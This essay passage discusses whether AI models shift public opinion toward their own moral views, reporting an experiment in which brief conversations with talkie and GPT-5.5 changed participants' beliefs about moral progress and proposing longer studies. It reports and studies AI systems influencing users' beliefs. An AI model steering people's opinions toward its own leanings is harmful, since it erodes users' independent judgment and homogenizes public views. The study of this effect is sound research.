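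### Models that influence the opinions they match

If models bring public opinion closer to their own, the match will improve whether or not their values are true.

Yakura and colleagues found that a short session with a model can change how people see moral history. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Beforehand, both groups thought on average that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. On a seven-point scale, that gap fell from 0.80 points to slightly below zero among those who talked with talkie, but only from 0.61 to 0.54 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. The share who said people value morality less now than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% with talkie and from 54% to 50% with GPT-5.5.

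The researchers measured this within minutes. Participants knew which kind of model they had, and they asked talkie a good deal about women and minorities, topics on which the past compares badly with the present. The experiment didn't test whether anyone changed a moral opinion, but it does show that models can influence people's sense of whether morality has improved, the kind of belief that makes Huemer's argument persuasive.

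A realist can answer that reformers have always influenced the opinions that later vindicated them. Nobody distrusts the success of abolitionism because abolitionists persuaded people, and a model that changes minds with good arguments could be part of the same process. That is true, but people also come to agree for worse reasons. Hassan describes a 1930s experiment in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. Their judgments of the movement differed widely at first and converged when they had to describe it to a group. Reformers also had to defeat opponents who could reach the same public, whereas a large share of the public now talks to models from a few companies, and those models have many of the same leanings.

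Researchers could look for this influence in newer surveys by comparing the opinions of people who use models heavily and people who rarely use them, but they would have to allow for differences in age and education. An experiment that randomly gave some people access to models for several months would be more convincing, especially if it also measured whether any change in opinion lasted after the access ended.
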